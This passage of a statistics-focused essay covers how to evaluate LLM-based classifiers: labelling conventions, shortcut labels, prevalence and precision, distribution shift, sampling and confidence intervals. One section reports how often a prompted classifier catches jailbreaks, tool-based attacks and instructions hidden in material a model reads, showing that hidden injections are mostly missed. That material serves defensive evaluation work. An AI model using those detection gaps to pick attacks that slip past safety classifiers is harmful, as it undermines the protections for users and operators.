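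Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, tested several chat models on the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts attacks into nine types, including "Unknown". Meher gave the models a description of each attack and the names of the types, with no definitions. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.95, about the same as classifiers trained on the database. On "Unknown", which makes up about a tenth of the labels, the three commercial models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while two of the trained classifiers scored 0.61 and 0.65.

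Meher's explanation is that a model can't learn what the coders mean by "Unknown" without seeing labelled examples. If a report says gunmen attacked a village but gives few details, coders might choose "Armed Assault" or "Unknown", depending on how much detail their project requires. The models in this comparison are now old, and a newer one might guess better, but the same prompt would still give it no rule to follow.

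### The classifier's error or the test's?

Whether Jev was wrong about the hate speech posts depends on what the classifier is for. A moderator who wants to remove calls for violence doesn't need a label that also covers praise for a hate group. For this moderator, Jev's literal reading may be right, and the test measures the wrong construct. A researcher who wants to extend the original dataset to new posts needs the annotators' rule, so the same answers are errors. But the researcher should first check that the prompt states the rule, because Jev can't apply a rule it wasn't given.

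In both cases the labels are correct by the dataset's own definition, so rechecking them against the original guidelines would find no errors. Because the labels follow that definition, the comparison with trained classifiers is also hard to interpret. Part of the published model's 18-point lead on the hate speech data may come from fitting one project's rules, which doesn't help someone with different rules.

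An ad hoc test can contain unstated conventions even if one person wrote both the prompt and the labels. Suppose the developer of the fraud classifier counts customers who lie to get refunds as fraudsters but didn't say so in the prompt. If the classifier misses six such conversations, the prompt needs a sentence that states the convention. The developer can find these cases by reading every disagreement and asking whether a person who had only the prompt could have known the expected answer. Finding them in advance is hard because, as Šuppa and Kopčan found, a task's description doesn't show whether its labels will be plain enough for a prompt.

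A developer who likes the classifier may explain away its real mistakes as unstated conventions. One safeguard is to write down the missing rule and apply it to every item in the test set, including those where it counts against the classifier.

### Labels that a word count can predict

A bad classifier can score well on a test set if something other than the construct predicts the labels. Suppose a developer has no real conversations about fraud and asks a chat model to write 200 in which the user wants help with fraud and, in a separate prompt, 200 ordinary ones. The developer labels each conversation according to its prompt. All the labels may be correct, but if the model gave every scammer a backstory, the fraud conversations will be longer, and a program that only counts words might classify 90% of the test set correctly.

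Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, call such labels provenance-inherited, because they come from the way someone produced an item and not from a blind reading of it. They propose a measure called validation power, which shows how much better than such a shortcut a classifier could do on a given label set. The procedure has six steps:

1. Decide how the classifier will see the items: one at a time, or in pairs from which it picks one.
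2. Build crude predictors that have no access to the construct. One uses only length. Another uses surface features such as punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. A third tries to recognise which prompt or model produced the item.
3. Train them on part of the data and measure how well the best one agrees with the labels on the rest, with a correction for chance.
4. Repeat this with shuffled labels, to see what score luck alone can produce.
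5. Measure how well people agree with the labels when they see the items in the same way, and give a confidence interval.
6. Subtract the crude predictor's agreement from the human agreement.

validation power = human agreement − agreement of the best crude predictor

In a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the usual correction for chance turns an accuracy of a into 2a − 1. A word counter that is right 90% of the time scores 0.80. If careful readers agree with 96% of the labels, they score 0.92, so the validation power, which is the gap between the two scores, is only 0.12. The fraud classifier's accuracy of 92.5% becomes 0.85, hardly better than the word counter's score. If the word counter were right only 55% of the time, it would score 0.10, the validation power would be 0.82, and the same 92.5% would be much better evidence.

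Chen and colleagues ran their crude predictors on five public datasets that researchers use to test model judges (language models whose verdicts serve as reference labels) and similar systems. In four of these, the task is to pick the better of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Crude predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Each answer's role in the pair | 54.7% |
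| RewardBench | Each answer's role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Each answer's role in the pair | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| Comparison set with inherited labels | Each answer's role in the pair | 99.6% |

RewardBench tried to stop models from scoring well by choosing longer answers, but overcorrected. The preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

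Chen and colleagues expected human votes to be harder to predict from surface features than labels that depend on how someone produced the answers, but the MT-Bench votes were the easiest of the public labels to predict. The voters may really have favoured answers of a certain length, or the theory may be incomplete, and the data don't show which.

Chen and colleagues also stress that the first step, choosing between single items and pairs, can change the result completely. They overstate the support for this from the public datasets, because they compare a chance-corrected score for single items with plain accuracy for pairs. When both are corrected for chance, the scores on MT-Bench are 0.30 for single items and 0.35 for pairs, and on RewardBench they are 0.30 and 0.25.

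A high score for a crude predictor doesn't prove that a particular classifier took the same shortcut. The crude predictors learned from the labels, but a prompted classifier has never seen them, so it benefits only if it already has a matching bias, such as finding long conversations more suspicious. Shortcuts also seem to be specific to each dataset. In the two cases where Chen and colleagues could test a predictor on a dataset it hadn't learned from, its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.16 and 0.11. A classifier fine-tuned on the developer's generated conversations is at much greater risk, because it can learn from them that long ones are about fraud. Chen and colleagues have not yet measured how much inherited labels inflate the accuracy of a real judge.

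RM-Bench, the least predictable of the four, has a design that developers can copy. It includes each pair in three levels of style, so that style and label are no longer correlated. The fraud developer could use both prompts to generate long and short conversations, and polite and careless ones. Someone who can't see the prompts should then label the results. This person would also catch conversations that don't match their prompt, such as one meant to show a request for help with fraud, but written so cautiously by the model that the user only asks how scams work.

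## Does a test score hold on the data the classifier will meet?

Suppose the fraud developer has a clear definition, correct labels and a test set that no word counter can solve. The test still consists of 400 conversations the developer collected, but the classifier will run on whatever users type next month. Researchers call any difference between these two sets of data a distribution shift.

Three kinds of shift affect the scores in different ways. The prevalence can change, as when half of the test conversations involve fraud but perhaps only one in a hundred live conversations does. The inputs within each class can change, for example if real scammers are subtler than those in the test. The definition of the category can also change, for example if the company decides that lying to get a refund now counts as fraud.

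### When the category is rare

Recall depends only on the positives and specificity only on the negatives, so mixing the same positives and negatives in a different ratio changes neither. It does change precision, which depends on both the correct flags among the positives and the false alarms among the negatives.

Let r be the recall, s the specificity and p the prevalence. Positives make up a share p of all inputs, and the classifier flags a share r of them, which gives rp correct flags. Negatives make up 1 − p, and the classifier wrongly flags a share 1 − s of them, which gives (1 − s)(1 − p) false alarms. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

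precision = rp / (rp + (1 − s)(1 − p))

The fraud classifier has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If users seek help with fraud in 100 of 10,000 live conversations, it correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 585, or 15.4%, compared with 94.7% on the balanced test.

| Prevalence | Correct flags per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision | Accuracy |
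|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 92.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | about 95% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | about 95% |

Accuracy goes up slightly as precision falls sharply, so a developer who watches only accuracy won't notice the problem. Specificity would have to be about 99.1% for half of the flags to be right at 1% prevalence. That would mean about two false alarms on the developer's 200 negatives instead of ten.

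If the category becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence against deceptive media that stops 90% of attacks. If 1% of interactions are attacks and the defence lets 99% of harmless interactions pass, its precision is 47.6%. If only 0.1% are attacks, it has to let 99.9% of harmless interactions pass to reach about the same precision.

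*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how badly a developer can misjudge a detector's precision by assuming it is fixed. One pool of data contained only positives, so the detector could not raise a false alarm and its precision was 100%. In a second pool, 82% of the items were positives and precision was 91.0%. Precision averaged 95.5% over these two pools, but it was 18.3% on a third pool, where 10.5% of the items were positives. The detector wrongly flags about 36% of negatives, and the first two pools had too few negatives to make this obvious.

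The formula gave 17.7% for the third pool, very close to the actual figure. This success is limited because the calculation used the third pool's own prevalence and recall, which a developer usually doesn't know for live data.

Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and finds that the practical ranking of a single detector and an ensemble of several reverses when such images are rare. At 1% prevalence, the single detector has a precision of 56.5% and the ensemble 12.8%. The ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high, and the figures imply that it catches only about 6% more of the generated images.

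Since the live prevalence is rarely known, *Evaluating Deception* recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible prevalences. The fraud developer could say that precision is probably between 2% and 15% if fraud makes up between 0.1% and 1% of conversations.

### When the inputs within a class change

The formula requires the classifier's recall and specificity on live data. The test figures apply to live data only if the live positives and negatives resemble those in the test set. For example, a blood test that separates very ill patients from healthy volunteers may do much worse in a clinic, where some patients have an early form of the disease and others have a different disease with similar symptoms. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias.

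Test sets for LLM-based classifiers often don't match the real mix of data, because typical positives take a lot of labeling to find. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites a finding that less than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful. At that rate, someone who wants 1,000 hateful posts has to label more than 33,000 random ones. A developer can reduce the labeling by searching for obvious words or asking a chat model for examples, but will mostly get blatant cases.

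In the last section's example, the fraud classifier's specificity was 40% on conversations in which victims ask how someone tricked them. Suppose these make up 5% of live negatives. Overall specificity then falls from 95% to about 92%, and precision at 1% prevalence falls from 15.4% to 10.5%. Suppose also that half of the live positives are disguised requests, and that the classifier catches 60% of those. Recall then falls to 75% and precision to 8.9%.

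A test can also understate how well a classifier will perform. *Evaluating Deception* warns that a test with deliberately difficult harmless cases may overstate the false-alarm rate on typical traffic. If the developer had used only victims' questions as negatives, the measured specificity of 40% would be far too low an estimate for typical traffic.

Recall can vary enormously between kinds of input that share a label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, had a prompted Llama-3.1-8B decide whether inputs to an AI system were malicious. It flagged 4.4% of the benign inputs and these shares of the malicious ones:

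| Kind of malicious input | Recall |
|---|---|
| Plain requests for harmful content | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks, which use tricks such as role play to get around a model's safety training | 60.0% |
| Attacks through an AI agent's tools | 21.5% |
| Instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as emails | 7.1% |

A test set with only plain harmful requests would give a recall of about 86% and would not reveal that the classifier misses nearly all hidden instructions. The model is small and dates from 2024, so a current one would probably do better, but any single recall figure for "malicious inputs" would still depend on the share of each type in the test set.

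### Leaving out a whole source

A developer can roughly estimate how well a test score will hold on new data by testing on data from a source that wasn't used to build the classifier. Fomin did this with linear probes, which are small statistical classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 inputs, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two datasets that were nearly the same, which left 17.

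Researchers usually test such a classifier by cross-validation. They shuffle all the data, split it into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been tested on. The training data then includes similar examples from the same dataset as each test example. Fomin's alternative, leave-one-dataset-out, trains on 16 of the 17 datasets, tests on the remaining one, and repeats until each dataset has been tested on.

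The results are in AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Jev's 98% on injected instructions, mentioned earlier, was also an AUC. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so a change in prevalence alone can't lower it.

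For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Out of 1,000 pairs of a malicious and a benign input, the probe would put about 88 in the wrong order instead of 4. Across four models, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Accuracy when trained on the same source | Accuracy when the source was left out |
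|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Enron emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The Enron emails are all benign, so any that the classifier flags are false positives. The false-positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. At 90% recall and 1% prevalence, this increase alone would reduce precision from 53% to 5%.

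The scores probably fell because the probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so for those, identifying the source of an input is enough to label it correctly. A separate classifier trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. But the evidence for this explanation is incomplete. When Fomin removed 14 internal features that looked like shortcuts, AUC hardly changed, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

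Part of the measured fall in AUC may also come from how it is calculated. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and Fomin pools the scores before computing AUC. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, a negative example from one dataset can score above a positive example from another, even when each probe ranks its own inputs well.

These numbers don't apply directly to prompted classifiers, which haven't trained on the datasets, but the design still helps someone writing a prompt. A developer with fraud examples from three sources, such as a regulator's website, a chat model and a few colleagues, could revise the prompt using two of them and test it on the third.

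A left-out dataset still only approximates live data. Fomin notes that the method understates the gap if the datasets were made in similar ways, and that it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles attackers who adapt to it. *HateDay* (2024) gets closer to real use by testing hate speech detectors on data representative of a day on Twitter, as well as on academic datasets. It scores them by average precision, which combines precision at all levels of recall and depends on how common hate speech is in the data. A lower score on the Twitter data could therefore mean that hate speech is rarer there, harder to recognise, or both.

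### Offline and live evaluation

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images, including images that are not in any database of known material. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections on offline evaluation, which uses a fixed set of labelled images, and online evaluation, which uses real uploads. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why precision on a held-out set can be very different from precision on real traffic.

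Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught 61.3% of the labelled abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. This is a serious failing in itself, and it also makes overall recall depend on the racial mix of the abuse images a platform receives. If recall were 88% for all other groups, overall recall would be 85% when images tagged as Black made up 10% of the abuse images, and 77% when they made up 40%.

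The live evaluation compared the new classifier with OpenAI's existing tool on user-uploaded images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. It also reports that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool. The second result follows from the first, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag 1 / 0.52, or 1.9, times as likely to be right.

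This is good evidence that reviewers would see fewer false alarms. It doesn't give the precision, because a rise from 10% to 19% and one from 40% to 77% would both fit. It also doesn't give the recall, since both tools may miss the same images.

Two companies that tried the classifier early reported very different results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, while at invideo AI one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, because fal's covers only high-confidence flags and a ban is a different outcome from a reviewer's confirmation. Differences in prevalence or inputs could also contribute to the gap.

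### When the category changes its meaning

When the meaning of a category changes, some of the reference labels become wrong, even if the live conversations stay the same. Suppose the fraud test includes 12 conversations in which customers lie to get a refund. The developer labelled them as negatives, and the classifier flagged two of them. If the company now counts such lies as fraud, those 12 conversations become positives, and recall falls from 90% (180 of 200) to 85.8% (182 of 212), although the classifier's answers are the same.

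A developer can easily change a prompted classifier's definition and forget to update the labels. If the new prompt makes the classifier flag all 12 conversations, a test with the old labels will count ten of those flags as new false alarms. The remedy is to relabel the existing examples under the new definition and add examples of anything the old test set didn't cover.

### What unlabelled live data can show

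Once the classifier is running, the developer has thousands of live conversations and the classifier's output for each, but no labels. The developer can still make estimates from these data, though each estimate depends on an assumption.

The share of flagged conversations can be used to estimate the prevalence. Flags consist of correct flags and false alarms, so the share flagged is rp + (1 − s)(1 − p). Solving for p gives:

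p = (share flagged − (1 − s)) / (r + s − 1)

If the classifier flags 5.85% of live conversations, the estimate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1%. The developer can put this into the precision formula and get 15.4% without labelling anything new.

The method assumes that recall and specificity are the same on live data as on the test. When the category is rare, even a small difference can change the estimate a lot. If live specificity is 96% instead of 95%, the same share of flags implies a prevalence of 2.2%. If it is 94%, the formula gives −0.2%, which is impossible. In this example, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a small error in the false-alarm rate can shift the estimate by more than the true prevalence.

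Under the same assumption, the developer can also adjust the classifier's probabilities. Suppose that on the balanced test, 90% of the conversations with a stated probability of 0.90 involve fraud, which is odds of 9 to 1. At 1% prevalence, the odds before reading a conversation are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the adjusted odds are 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%.

A developer can estimate accuracy from the classifier's average confidence, which is the mean probability it gave to the answers it chose. If the classifier is 99% sure about 60 conversations and 80% sure about 40, the estimate is 91.4%. This works if the probabilities are well calibrated on the live data.

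A model's average confidence may not match its accuracy. *TypedBench* tested models on assigning support tickets to priority levels using a stated rule. In one version, a line that the rule depended on was removed, so two levels fitted equally well and no model could expect to be right much more than half the time. The model Jev still gave its top choice an average probability of 0.89. On the benchmark's main questions, however, Jev's average confidence was lower than its accuracy.

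One could measure the gap between confidence and accuracy on the test set and subtract it from the confidence figure for live data. This no longer assumes that the model is calibrated, but it does assume that the gap stays the same. In *TypedBench*, the same model could be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

No calculation can remove the need for some such assumption. For example, suppose 100 users in 10,000 live conversations want help with fraud and the classifier catches 90 of them, so its recall is 90%. The same text and answers could also occur if another 100 users wanted help with a new kind of scam that looks like ordinary business advice. The classifier would have missed all of them, and its recall would be 45%. Any method that uses only the text and the classifier's answers must give the same estimate in both cases.

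Unlabelled data are better for detecting that the inputs have changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested an alarm for such shifts on four safety classifiers, in 800 trials. The alarm detected 91.5% of the shifts and went off in 5.6% of the comparison streams, which had no shift. Such an alarm can't show whether accuracy has fallen, because a classifier may still classify the new inputs accurately, but it gives the developer a reason to label a fresh sample of live traffic.

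## How should the test examples be chosen, and how many are needed?

A developer can use a fresh sample of live traffic to draw conclusions about the rest of the traffic only if the conversations were selected at random with known probabilities. Statisticians call this a probability sample. In the simplest kind, every conversation has the same chance of selection. Other designs give some conversations a higher chance and correct for it afterwards. Either way, the developer can work out how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth without assuming anything about how scammers write.

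### What hand-picked and generated examples can show

A developer can't estimate recall on live traffic from conversations picked because they looked interesting, since each conversation's chance of being selected is unknown. Such conversations can still reveal a weakness. If colleagues write 40 disguised requests for help with fraud and the classifier misses 16, the prompt needs work, however rare such requests are. Hand-picked and generated examples can also cover kinds of fraud that a random sample would probably miss, and the developer can rerun them after every change to the prompt to see whether old mistakes have come back.

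It is safest to report recall for each kind of example, because F1 and precision both depend on the share of positives. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) presents a benchmark for deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. Positives make up 97.3% of the pairs in one part of the benchmark and 10.2% in another, so a program that always answers yes has an F1 of 98.6% on the first and 18.5% on the second.

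### A random sample of a rare category

Suppose the fraud classifier handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, 1% of which involve fraud, and the developer can afford 1,000 labels. A simple random sample will contain about 10 positives, though by luck it could easily contain 5 or 15. If the classifier flagged 9 out of 10, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98%. (If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall.)

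The same 1,000 labels measure specificity well. If the classifier leaves 940 of about 990 negatives unflagged, the interval is 93.4% to 96.1%. How well a sample measures recall depends on the number of positives it contains, not on its total size.

Lawyers have long faced this problem when searching large document collections for the few that matter to a case. They often use samples of 385 or 2,400 documents, which give a margin of error of 5 or 2 percentage points when estimating a share of the whole collection. But *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that the margin for recall is several times larger. At 1% prevalence, a sample of 2,400 conversations contains only about 24 positives from which to estimate recall. If the classifier catches 22 of them, the interval for recall is 74% to 98%, a half-width of about 12 points.

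### Intervals for small samples

The best-known interval for a proportion relies on the normal distribution (the bell curve). If a classifier gets a share p of n items right, the 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for language model evaluations. It works for large samples, but for 9 correct answers out of 10 it gives an interval of 71% to 109%. For 10 out of 10 the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that ten correct answers prove the classifier never fails.

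Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated evaluations with known true accuracy. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. The bootstrap, which resamples the test items many times to estimate how much the score varies, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

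They recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval, which gave the 60% to 98% above, comes from asking which true values are compatible with the observed score. With z = 1.96 it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian interval starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely and updates this with the results. For s correct answers out of n, it is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. The "exact" interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

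| Method | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 180 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71% to 109% | 100% to 100% | 86% to 94% |
| Wilson | 60% to 98% | 72% to 100% | 85% to 93% |
| Bayesian | 59% to 98% | 72% to 99.8% | 85% to 93% |
| Exact | 55% to 99.7% | 69% to 100% | 85% to 94% |

The choice of method hardly matters for the 180 out of 200 positives in the developer's original test. It does matter for rare categories, where even a test with 1,000 labels may contain only ten positives. F1 needs a separate method because it isn't a simple proportion, and Bowyer and colleagues give a Bayesian one that uses the four cells of the two-by-two table.

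All these methods assume that the developer fixed the sample size in advance. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that an interval is biased if the same sample is also used to decide when to stop. A developer who keeps labelling until recall looks good enough will tend to stop when the estimate is too high by chance.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged conversations separately

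The classifier's output can help the developer find positives. The classifier flags 58,500 of the million conversations, 9,000 of them correctly. The 941,500 it leaves unflagged include 1,000 positives. The developer could label 500 conversations from each group.

The flagged half of the sample will contain about 77 real cases of fraud, so the precision estimate is 15.4%, with an interval of 12.5% to 18.8%. The simple random sample would have contained only about 59 flagged conversations, giving an interval of roughly 8% to 27%.

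Recall is still uncertain because misses are so rare among the unflagged conversations that a sample of 500 contains none 59% of the time. By a common rule of thumb, finding none in n items rules out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 3/n. For a sample of 500, that limit is 0.6%, or about 5,650 of the 941,500 unflagged conversations. If the classifier caught 9,000 and missed 5,650, its recall would be 61%.

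To estimate recall from this design, the developer has to give each labelled conversation a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection. A flagged conversation had a chance of 500 in 58,500, so it stands for 117 conversations, while an unflagged one stands for 1,883. In general:

estimated recall = total weight of flagged positives / total weight of all positives

Suppose the sample contains 77 correct flags and one miss. The weighted estimate is 77 × 117 / (77 × 117 + 1,883), or 83%. Without the weights it would be 77 out of 78, or 99%. The weighted estimate also changes sharply with each miss. It is 100% with no misses, 83% with one and 71% with two, so it can't be close to the true value of 90%.

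*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studied this design for document searches. In one example, the true recall was 25%, but estimates from 100 labels in each group averaged 31%. Webber also noted that people who test their own system and report only the estimate have a perverse incentive to use a small sample, because it makes them less likely to find a miss.

Normal intervals did badly here too. In simulations of legal searches, they contained the true recall 86% of the time, and in one real competition the interval for a team's recall went up to 107%. Webber recommends a Bayesian interval that estimates the number of positives in each group separately and combines the estimates by simulation. It contained the true recall 95% of the time in the same simulations.

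Moving labels to the unflagged group narrows the interval for recall somewhat. Webber found that a split of 20% flagged and 80% unflagged gave nearly the narrowest intervals for recall in a range of cases. If the fraud developer labeled 800 unflagged examples and found no misses, they could rule out a recall below about 72%, but the interval for precision would widen to roughly 11% to 21%.

### Using the classifier's scores

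Most of the positives that a classifier misses may score fairly close to its threshold. Suppose the classifier flags conversations with a probability above 0.5, and that 41,500 of the unflagged conversations score between 0.05 and 0.5 while the other 900,000 score lower. The developer still labels 500 flagged conversations, but now takes 400 of the remaining labels from the 41,500 higher-scoring unflagged conversations and 100 from the rest.

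If nearly all the misses are in the near-miss group, the developer will find about 10. Each represents about 104 conversations (41,500 / 400), which gives an estimate of 1,038 misses and a recall of 90%. If the low-scoring group contains no misses, the interval for recall is about 83% to 94%, far narrower than before.

However, the 100 labels from the low-scoring group can't confirm that it contains no misses. Even if none of the 100 is a miss, 3% of the group, or 27,000 conversations, could still be misses. If all 500 unflagged labels went to this group and none was a miss, there could still be 5,400. The narrow interval therefore depends on the scores being informative.

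Suppose the classifier is confidently wrong about the last section's new scam, which looks like ordinary business advice. There are 2,000 of these conversations on top of the 10,000 cases so far, and the classifier gives them all a score near zero. Its true recall is then 9,000 out of 12,000, or 75%. About 80% of the time, the 100 low-scoring labels will include none of these conversations, and the developer will report a recall of about 90%. Otherwise, they will usually include one, which stands for 9,000 conversations and lowers the recall estimate to 47%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but a developer who runs the test once will get a recall estimate well above or well below the true value.

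Sampling by score has nevertheless worked well with large budgets. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Each item's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score. The system adds a small constant to the score so that every item can be selected, because weighting the sample can't correct for items that had no chance of selection. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

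In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, sampling by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more on high-risk items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few items with enormous weights dominated the estimate. Making the score less accurate barely changed the average estimate but widened the interval by up to 63%. Pinterest can tolerate some widening because it uses a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day per policy area.

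Sampling by a bad score can even be less efficient than sampling at random. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimated error rates on six datasets. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by score was slightly less efficient than random sampling. When they instead divided the items into groups (strata), fixed the number of labels for each group and sampled by score within it, random sampling would have needed about 65% more labels for the same precision. The strata stop a misleading score from drawing nearly all the labels to one part of the data. On a dataset of handwritten digits, however, sampling by score alone did better.

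Even simple strata can make recall estimates less variable. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, simulated a task with a rare category and took 60 items from each of ten strata. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

Weights are also useful when labels already exist but running the classifier on every example would cost too much. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a reduced dataset of financial transactions, keeps every illicit transaction and samples twice as many legitimate ones. Recall is therefore the same on the reduced set as on the full set, and weighting the legitimate transactions gives an estimate of precision on the full set.

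### Active testing

The designs so far fix each item's chance of selection before labelling starts. Active testing can update these chances as labels come in. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) set each item's chance of selection in proportion to how badly they expect the model to do on it. They estimate this with a second model, called a surrogate, which makes its own prediction of each label.

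A plain average over such a sample makes the model look worse than it is, because the sample is full of hard items. The correction gives the item chosen at step m this weight:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

N is the number of items in the pool, M is the total number of labels the developer will buy, and q is the chance that the item would be selected at that step. If all remaining items have the same chance, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If the pool is much larger than the budget, an item with twice that chance counts about half as much. The model's estimated average error is the mean of each labeled item's error times its weight.

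On image classification tasks, active testing needed between a quarter and half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. But when Kossen and colleagues used the tested model's own uncertainty to choose items, the estimates for one model were worse than with random sampling. If a model is confident in its worst mistakes, they are less likely to be chosen for labeling. In that case, choosing items with a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, worked best, probably because it made different mistakes. The fraud developer could likewise use a model from another company to choose which conversations to label.

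Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to use it on language models by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retraining it. On four text classification tasks, the typical estimation error was 32% lower than with random sampling. The researchers used Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models and estimated a loss based on probabilities, so the reduction could be quite different for recall on a rare category.

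The method failed when a strong surrogate chose items from SST-2, a collection of film review sentences. It favored items with surprising labels, and many of those labels were wrong. Of the 45 items whose labels were most surprising given the tested model's predictions, 75% were mislabeled. Berrada and colleagues got good results again after removing the suspicious items.

### Comparing two classifiers

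Developers often want to know which of two prompts is better. Suppose the current prompt is 92% accurate, a new one is 94% accurate, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

It helps a great deal to run both prompts on the same items and compare them item by item. Suppose their answers differ on 6% of items, with only the new prompt right on 4% and only the old one right on 2%. Score each item 1 if only the new prompt is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.02 and the variance is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596. Miller gives a formula for the number of items, which here becomes:

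n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0596 / 0.02² ≈ 1,170

The developer therefore needs about 1,200 items. With 400 items, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 37%. If the developer compared the two overall accuracies without pairing, the test would need about 2,550 items, because differences in item difficulty would add noise.

For a yes/no classifier, the developer can run both prompts on 1,200 unlabelled conversations and label only the 70 or so on which the prompts disagree. When the prompts give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so labelling that conversation wouldn't help show which is better. This method shows which prompt is more accurate on the 1,200 conversations, but not how accurate either one is.

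If fraud is rare in those conversations, accuracy depends mostly on false alarms. Comparing recall requires enough positives on which the prompts disagree, so the same sampling problem arises. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language model evaluations, can do the paired calculations.

### Near-duplicates count for less

All these calculations assume the items are independent. Generated examples often aren't, because a chat model may write ten versions of the same scam. Live traffic can have the same problem if one user sends fifty similar messages. A classifier that misses one version will probably miss the others, so the tenth adds little information.

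Statisticians measure this with the design effect. If items come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), then:

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the developer's 200 positives are ten versions each of 20 scams, with a correlation of 0.3 between versions of the same scam. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 conversations give about as much information as 54 independent ones. The interval for a recall of 90% runs from about 79% to 96%, instead of 85% to 93%.

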